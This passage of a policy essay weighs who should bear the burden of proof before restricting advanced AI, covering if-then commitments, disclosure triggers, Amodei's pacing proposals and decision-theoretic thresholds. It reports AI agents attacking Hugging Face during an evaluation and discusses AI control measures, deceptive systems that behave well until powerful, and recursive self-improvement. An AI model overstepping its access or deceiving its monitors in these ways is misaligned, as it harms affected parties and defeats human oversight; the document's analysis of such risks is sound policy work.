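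Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and that a restriction lowers its probability by one in a trillion. The expected gain is

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-12} = 10^{4}$$

or 10,000 lives. A government that relied on this calculation would choose the restriction over a vaccination programme that was certain to save 9,000 people. Yet nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by one in a trillion, has no effect or slightly raises it. Broughel's remedy is to rely less on the calculation and to ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. If the argument survives that demand, he accepts that there may be good reason to spend a great deal.

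The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from a remote possibility. Most of the people who want a prohibition do not. Hinton's figure of 10% is nothing like one in a trillion, and a 10% chance of disaster would worry a person who had never heard of expected value. *AI as Normal Technology* replies that such figures have no basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That may well be right, but then nobody has a basis for calling the probability tiny either. The case becomes one of unknown probabilities, to which Gardiner's conditions apply. (Some critics go further and say that no evidence could ever refute a prediction of loss of control.)

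### Control through deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor base their position in *AI as Normal Technology* on the view that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that rising capability leads to loss of control only if AI systems also acquire enough power to do catastrophic damage. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will get that power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping it from getting that power.

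Opponents of early restrictions draw their methods for controlling AI largely from engineering and computer security. Operators can audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs and give it access only to what its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. A circuit breaker can halt the system when it crosses a set limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Organisations also extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they consider giving it important work.

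On this view, restricting development mostly addresses the wrong stage, and may do harm by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. Governments should instead build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that policymakers will have to adapt to effects they cannot foresee, and warns them against "the false comfort of prediction".

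The argument for control also depends on a prediction, though, that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if that is correct, the control problem is far more tractable. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes that control is enough without alignment. Unlike a machine that merely malfunctions, a capable system with goals of its own might search for gaps in its monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can detect it by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI.

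The OpenAI incident fits poorly with the 2025 essay's expectation that the risks would come mainly from deployment, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had trusted them with consequential work. However, the essay recommends tighter access and better monitoring, which might have prevented the attack.

"AI as Normal Technology" also makes an argument about the burden of proof that does not depend on its prediction. It argues that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may settle the matter. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the doubt. It therefore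 recommends that governments fund research, protect whistleblowers and require developers to be open about high-stakes systems. Developers would then bear part of the burden of producing evidence, but advocates of restriction would still bear the burden of proof.

But developers are also acting on a controversial belief, that they can control what they build, and the people who would suffer if the developers were wrong can reasonably reject it. Preventing one person from endangering another is among the least controversial reasons for a liberal state to limit anyone's freedom. The asteroid is also an easier case than AI, because astronomers could watch it indefinitely without bringing it closer.

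### Narayanan's new target for regulation

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

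Kapoor and Narayanan returned to safety in mid-September, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

The clearest change is in a short note Narayanan wrote later that month. He wrote that people do not have to supervise every task as long as the whole process leaves enough points at which they can oversee it, but that full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no human bottleneck, can break that balance. He called it arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or thresholds of harm. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement on fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not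 pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor approved of regulators who concentrated on the use of AI rather than its development, apart from exceptions such as transparency. A limit on full self-improvement would restrict development. According to OpenAI, nobody is doing it yet, so a limit adopted now would also come before any harm from it. The original essay allowed for this by advising policymakers to be ready to change course. Narayanan did not say who should have to prove what, and he saw no sign that superintelligence was close. Still, on full self-improvement he has moved towards the people who want developers to show control first.

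### When nobody can learn from the error

Trial and error works only if society survives its mistakes. Broughel accepts that if the risk from highly capable AI is existential, society may get only one chance to respond correctly, and that this seems to favour prevention. But he argues that prevention can increase the danger, because a pause or ban would restrain well-meaning companies and might give the advantage to rogue states, terrorists or hackers. This is a good objection to a ban in one country, but it is weaker against a treaty that controls the supply of advanced chips, if Miotti is right that few companies can make them.

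Broughel also tries to show that resilience should be the default even here. He sets out eight scenarios, which differ in whether human-level AI is feasible, how bad the risk is and how costly a solution would be. Resilience is the better choice in four, either approach might be better in the other four, and prevention never clearly wins. But in two of the four that favour resilience there is nothing to prevent, because the AI is impossible or benign, and in the other two prevention cannot work. Counting scenarios also leaves out how likely each one is and how much is at stake, so a single scenario in which a cheap precaution would have saved everyone's life could outweigh the other seven.

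Broughel suggests that governments generally wait for AI risks to emerge and then deal with them. He concedes that this may not work for existential risks, though he presumes that early signs of trouble would precede a catastrophe. A clumsy system probably would give such signs, but one that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending might not, unless the detection methods that Narayanan and Kapoor count on worked.

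Early signs also have to count as evidence when they appear. Broughel's first step requires proof that a problem is systemic, and he warns regulators against relying on a few isolated examples. But early signs would look like a few isolated failures in test environments. Thierer's exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm has the same problem, because experience of such a harm would come too late to help. Anyone who wants to keep the innocent-until-proven-guilty rule for superintelligence would have to say beforehand what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would justify restrictions.

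## The case that the burden should move as evidence comes in

People who take the middle position want governments to settle in advance what evidence would justify restricting AI. Governments would first require developers to disclose what they know about their systems, then name triggers, which are findings or events that bring stricter rules into force. If the evidence about control is inconclusive, advocates of restriction lose before a trigger occurs and developers lose after it. The position therefore applies the other two in sequence, and how cautious it is depends mostly on where its supporters would set the trigger.

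### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this idea its best-known form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024. (He has since joined Anthropic, and is married to its president.) In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay releasing the model, or even developing it, until they are. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

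Such a rule lets people agree on what to do while they disagree about whether or when AI will reach the capability. Someone who doubts it will ever happen gives up little by accepting the commitment, and someone who expects it next year gets a rule that is ready in time.

A commitment of this kind is harder to write for loss of control. Developers know roughly how to keep a model from helping with weapons, by training it to refuse and screening its answers. But if the dangerous capability is a model building its own successor, the safeguard would have to keep that successor under control, and nobody has shown that such a safeguard exists. So the "then" half of the commitment might amount to a ban of unknown length.

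A trigger also needs its own burden of proof, because tests may not show whether a model has reached the capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model did. If the company had required proof that the model was dangerous, it would have applied the lighter safeguards on the same test results.

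### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains why governments might want such an arrangement. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

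Governments can make the dilemma less severe by helping to produce evidence rather than simply waiting for it. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 paper in Science, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should do this by giving companies incentives to test models before release, having them disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

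These measures shift more of the burden of production to developers without moving the burden of proof, which may be why they attract such broad support. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, although he has generally opposed restrictions that come before demonstrated harm. The triggers, rather than these measures, specify what a government should do with the evidence once it has some.

### From disclosure to compulsory testing

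Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly moved through these stages, giving his reasons each time. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity, but he could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a policy sets a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

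He therefore supported only transparency laws, including one in California in 2025. Developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. They would not have to show that a model was safe, so anyone who wanted to stop one would still have to make the case for doing so.

By June 2026 he thought the evidence was sufficient for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that leading AI systems could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He now wanted outside testers to examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a release.

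Amodei followed the middle position only loosely. Nobody had named Mythos Preview's abilities in advance as the trigger for compulsory testing, and he judged afterwards that they were enough. The abilities were also evidence about cyberattacks, and he wrote only that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". One can defend extending the argument to loss of control because forecasts of one danger had come true, which makes forecasts of the others more credible. But a sceptic could accept everything he said about hacking and still reject that inference about control.

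He was also unclear about whether the government should block a model when tests are inconclusive. In one passage, he says the government may block a model if it determines that the model presents unacceptable risks, which would allow a model with inconclusive results to be released. In another, he compares AI models to airliners and wants the government to block those that do not meet high standards of safety, which would keep the same model from being released.

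Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might some day resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and call for harsher measures, but that governments should not adopt such measures before the evidence supports them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

A trigger has no effect if nobody can carry out the response. Employees of the leading AI companies raised this problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement they published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warn that AI may accelerate AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional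 means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not call for a slowdown now. It also does not specify what finding would justify one later, or who would have to prove it.

Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories. They include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. According to a tally made when the list was slightly shorter, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The share was much larger among senior researchers.

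The signatories had different reasons, but they could all sign because the statement leaves open what would trigger a slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when it would be necessary to slow down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao thinks the world is already in a deadly race that it can survive only by coordinating a slowdown. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

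Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, with some putting the chance of disaster at 2–20% and others above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. In effect, Soares wants the burden of proof to be on the engineers already. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks a stronger statement would have attracted fewer important signatories. The bridge comparison also assumes that some authority has the power to close the bridge. No such authority exists yet for AI development across several countries, and the signatories were asking for help to build one.

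### Limits on pace

By September, Amodei no longer thought that testing models before release was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which worried him because he thought more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

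Amodei proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees to confirm that they had, so a developer's own assurance would no longer be enough. Anthropic accepted such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei called on governments to require them at other companies. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

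The essay explains that he did not want a pause as early as 2023 because he thinks the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about how powerful ones go wrong.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

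Under the proposal, who bears the burden of proof depends on the restriction. The government would ordinarily have to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk before blocking it. But Amodei also wants to bar companies from passing certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security, which the companies would presumably have to demonstrate. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. That wait would apply without anyone having to prove anything, although an agency could extend it.

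In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how long the wait would delay automation. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. In his group's forecasts, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If Lifland is roughly right, the other limits would have to provide most of that time.

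Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait only 14 days, and links the difference to commercial pressure. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of models, six such waits would add 84 days. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, a benefit that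 these delay estimates don't include.

None of this amounts to a halt. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons, like Broughel's worry about rogue states, has less force against a verifiable treaty that China has also signed. The last assumes what the other side disputes. Amodei gives reasons to think that careful developers can make AI much safer, but he does not show that they could control a superintelligence. In all his essays, then, the burden stays on those who oppose building such a system at all, who would have to convince him that it cannot be done safely. Lifland would reverse that burden. He would pause AI research as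 soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and aim to prevent existentially dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely.

### When calls for evidence cause delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that companies can use demands for evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s gained years of sales by insisting that the science was unsettled. A high standard of proof also skews the picture of the risks. Researchers find it easier to document harms that are measurable and have happened before, and companies decide what to disclose about other risks, including loss of control, which is unprecedented and hard to measure.

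Casper and his colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 aims for such rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar. The two papers differ more in their warnings than in their recommendations, and a supporter of the middle position can accept both.

But the warning still applies before a trigger is reached, when developers can proceed by default. A company that benefits from that default has a reason to keep asking for one more study. Supporters can reduce this danger by setting a deadline. For instance, a law could bring the stricter rule into force after two years unless developers had by then produced specified evidence of control, so that delay would work against them. Amodei's waiting period is somewhat similar because it applies to a model without any finding of danger, but it lapses if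 the agency does nothing.

### Late and movable triggers

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research so much that capabilities improve at twice the previous pace. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluator METR, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. If the models had crossed it by 15 July, the company may have taken almost four months to recognise this. That is longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would have the law hold back a new model.

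The announcement also shows how much a threshold can depend on judgement. Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to keep a trigger from coming too late, but it also gives the company some freedom to choose the date.

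OpenAI's policy has a similar weakness. The company has promised to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. If the company alone can declare that the threshold has been met, outsiders who disagree have to prove their case without the company's evidence.

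A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf and publishes the company's own figures, but he sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. The measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become considerably more dangerous without its loss changing.

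Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks that, given the present state of risk assessment, officials deciding whether to block a particular model can hardly avoid contested judgement calls. A cap avoids many of these because it applies regardless of test results. But a government has to justify a cap with the evidence available now, whereas triggers let it postpone that justification.

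### Who chooses the triggers

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the companies are designing the rules that would bind them. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the requirement would cost its competitors more. As long as the commitments are voluntary, the company can revise them when they get in its way.

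Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of the engineers' salaries, he argues, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. If the AI industry's own backers pay them well, they may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

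METR's experience with Anthropic partly supports both sides. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that the company might have missed its own threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

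Amodei's November proposals answer part of the criticism. He would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and make testing compulsory, to be done by government agencies or testers they license. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted rules to suit itself would be unlikely to ask for the last two. Mowshowitz supports both, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

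A legislature could choose the triggers itself and let a regulator declare when they have been met. That would deal with Karpf's main objection, but the regulator would still need people who understand frontier models, and many such people work for the companies, used to work for them, or hope to.

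## What each kind of mistake would cost

How much evidence should be needed to trigger a restriction depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The mistake could be a false alarm, which restricts AI that people could have controlled, or a missed danger, which allows AI that they could not. With even rough estimates of both harms, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how likely a failure of control must be before a restriction is worthwhile.

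Let *p* be the probability that control fails if nobody restricts the AI, and *D* the loss if it does. Let *K* be the cost of the restriction, which is mostly the benefits people give up, and *e* the share of the risk that the restriction removes. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *pD*. With it, society pays *K* for certain and keeps whatever risk the restriction fails to remove, so the expected loss is *K* + (1 − *e*)*pD*. The restriction is worthwhile if it makes the expected loss smaller:

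$$K + (1-e)pD < pD \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{K}{eD}$$

Suppose *K* is 10 and *D* is 100, in the same unit. If the restriction works fully, the government should impose it once the chance of failure is above 10%. If it removes only half the risk, the threshold rises to 20%.

The threshold is a standard of proof that can be stated as a burden on either side. Either advocates of restriction have to show at least a 10% chance that control will fail, or developers have to show at least a 90% chance that it will hold. If everyone accepts the same estimate of *p*, the two versions are equivalent, and it hardly matters who formally bears the burden of proof. The burden matters a great deal when people cannot agree on *p*, or when nobody trusts any estimate of it, which is the case Gardiner had in mind. The formula also fails when *D* is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero,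 as in Pascal's mugging.

### Cheaper restrictions

Governments can usually choose something between a ban and doing nothing. Suppose compulsory safeguards would cost 2 and remove half the risk, while a ban would still cost 10 and remove all of it. The safeguards are worthwhile once *p* is above 4%. Moving from the safeguards to the ban costs another 8 and removes the other half of the risk, which is worthwhile only if *p* is above 16%. Having the safeguards as an option therefore raises the threshold for a ban from 10% to 16%. Someone who puts the risk at 12% should prefer the safeguards, even though a ban would be better than doing nothing.

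Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about how much risk the safeguards would remove. In November, Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make it very small. In the formula's terms, he expects a high *e* at a modest *K*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a domestic slowdown could not last that long because America's lead over China is much shorter. If he is right, the safeguards remove far less than half the risk, and the threshold for stronger measures falls again.

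They also disagree about how much a slowdown would cost the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy could still double every year during a slowdown, so people would give up some growth compared with a race but hardly any compared with today. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports the opposite view that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so nobody should give up much to delay it. That objection is stronger against broad restrictions than narrow ones, because a rule that forbids only superintelligence costs little while nobody can build it. The cost would come from anything else the rule stopped, such as larger data centres and better ordinary models.

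### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put growth and extinction into one calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to run it before stopping for good. Write *c* for consumption, *u* for the well-being people get from it, *g* for the growth rate and *δ* for the yearly risk. The best time to stop is when

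$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta} = 10$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. Society should stop when it reaches ten.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice in the model is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be about 55 times higher, and the chance that everyone had died by then would be about one in three. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of two instead of one), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so two governments could agree about everything to do with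 AI and still reach very different decisions.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as raise their incomes. As people get richer, they benefit less from additional consumption, but an additional year of life does not lose its value in the same way. This strengthens the case for going ahead, since supporters of rapid development rely heavily on its medical benefits. But the model assumes that everyone knows the yearly risk and that it never changes. Nobody in the model can learn whether the AI is safe, so it cannot show whether it would be better to wait and find out.

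### When the developer holds the evidence

The threshold formula does not settle who must produce the evidence about *p*, although this can change the outcome. Suppose that the threshold is 10% and the government puts the risk at 8%, so it would let the developer go ahead. The developer then runs a test. Four times out of five, such a test lowers the estimate to 4%, and one time out of five it raises it to 24%. (The average is still 8%, as it should be before anyone knows the result.)

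If the law does not require disclosure, the developer can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A government that hears nothing and keeps its 8% estimate of the risk will then allow a system with a 24% chance of disaster. Under a duty to disclose, it would stop that system and let the others proceed. Using the earlier figures, where a successful system is worth 10 units and a failure does 100 units of harm, permission without disclosure is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. With disclosure it is worth 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8. The gain of 2.8 comes entirely from moving the burden of production, because the threshold and the rule about who loses when there is doubt stay the same.

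A government might take the developer's silence as a sign that the test went badly, but only if it knew that the developer had run the test. A developer that expected the government to draw this conclusion might decide not to run it.

### Red, amber and green lights

A test is rarely as informative as that one. The Lancaster economist Kim Kaivanto models weak tests in a paper on AI regulation, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). The model borrows from signal detection theory, which describes how to act on a noisy reading, such as a blip on a radar screen. A regulator sees a test score that tends to be higher for harmful innovations than for harmless ones, and has to decide how high a score justifies stopping an innovation.

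The best cut-off for the test score depends on a ratio. The numerator is how much worse it is to restrict a harmless innovation than to allow it, multiplied by the probability that it is harmless. The denominator is how much worse it is to allow a harmful innovation than to restrict it, multiplied by the probability that it is harmful. If the ratio is very low, almost any score would justify a restriction, so the regulator shows a red light without waiting for the test. If it is very high, no realistic score would justify a restriction, so the light is green. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator waits and monitors.

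When the test cannot distinguish harmful from harmless innovations at all, the amber range disappears. The result is red if the ratio is below one and green if it is above one, which is the same rule as the threshold formula. With *K* at 10, *D* at 100 and a fully effective restriction, the ratio is one when *p* is 10%.

Better tests greatly widen the amber range. In Kaivanto's example of a weak test, the average scores of harmful and harmless innovations differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Under his formulas, the red zone is then below a ratio of about 0.57 and the green zone is above about 1.75. If the averages differ by two standard deviations, the regulator should show red without waiting only if the ratio is below roughly 1 to 1,500. For a system with a 20% chance of failure, the ratio is 0.44, so the regulator should restrict it at once if the test is weak but run the test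 first if it is strong.

In this model, poor evidence is a reason to decide now on the basis of costs, unless there is some prospect of better tests. People often treat it as a reason to wait for more evidence. Kaivanto also concludes that, in politics, people who distrust the science behave as if the tests had no power, so each group goes straight to red or green according to its own view of the costs. That seems to describe many arguments about AI.

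Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes for amber cases, where a company tries its product on a small scale for a limited time while the regulator watches. This keeps possible damage low enough that waiting is sensible. He thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose AI models, but not the models themselves. If the danger is that a system escapes the trial, limiting the number of customers does little to limit the damage.

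The model counts the dangers that a restriction itself creates, which regulators call countervailing risks, as part of the loss from restricting. It does not assign the burden of proof, because Kaivanto uses mild versions of precaution and its rival, the innovation principle, and neither includes a rule about who has to prove what.

### The value of waiting

Go back to the original figures and suppose that *p* is 5%. This is below the threshold of 10%, so the government should not impose a permanent ban. Developing now is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Now suppose that the government could delay development at a cost of 1, which covers the research and the lost time. If the delay reveals whether people can control the system, society will build it only if they can, which is worth

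$$0.95 \times 10 - 1 = 8.5$$

If the delay reveals nothing, society will build the system anyway and lose 1, leaving 4. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a 22% chance of revealing the truth, because 4 + 0.22 × 4.5 is about 5. Even if the research would detect only four out of five uncontrollable systems, the delay would be worth 7.6.

| Chance that control fails | Worth of developing now | Worth of never developing | Worth of waiting and learning the truth | Most that the truth is worth paying for |
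|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Knowledge is most valuable to someone whose estimate of the risk is close to the threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject a delay that means a loss of 1, even if the delay were certain to give the answer. At 50%, a ban is better than developing now, but a delay that gives the answer is better than either.

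The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea behind this example in a 1974 paper on whether to develop a wilderness. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting lets society build later, once it knows more about what the wilderness is worth. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, which economists call option value (or, in this version, quasi-option value), and a fair comparison adds it to the cost of building now. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

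Uncertainty creates this value only if there is some prospect of learning and one of the choices is harder to undo than the other. Kaivanto summarises later work by Christian Gollier and colleagues, published in 2000, in which greater scientific uncertainty calls for stricter early limits on a substance that accumulates irreversibly. The result holds only under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or the kind of risk they face. Option value can also favour going ahead, since the deaths of patients who miss a new medicine during a delay are irreversible too.

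Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), apply similar reasoning to the speed of adoption. In their model, a new technology makes industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Society grows more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to go back to the old one. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because society has more to lose by committing too early. Firms adopt too quickly if they don't have to pay for all the damage they cause.

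They are mainly concerned with misuse of a technology that already exists. They do not model a system that is dangerous while its developers are still building or testing it, as OpenAI's agents were. A slow rollout would come too late for that danger, so the delay would have to apply to development.

### Whether a delay would teach anything

The result of the waiting example depends on the chance of learning, and people who have thought hard about AI disagree about that chance. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught very little. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. On this view, the chance of learning was close to zero in 2023 and is now well above the 22% in the example.

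Amodei asked what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. That is a good question about laboratory research, but a delay would have had other uses. Governments could have trained inspectors, written laws and worked out how to verify a treaty. Amodei says that slowing down now would give society more time for public deliberation, and it would have done so in 2023 too. He can answer that people would have been deliberating about risks whose form they could not yet see. In June, he referred to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot anticipate what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. A slowdown delayed until research is more productive may therefore come when the technology is harder to control.

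Other writers think that researchers learn about control only by building more capable systems. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the years of mostly theoretical alignment research did very little to show how to align powerful AI, and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. One of its examples is Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", begun in 2016, which it describes as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. The author expects that a pause would bring another such period, in which plausible but false theories would become entrenched because nobody could test them. Decker similarly argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that early theorists identified the basic problem of a machine that does things people don't want, but pictured a discrete program with the goals of an agent and did not foresee machine learning.

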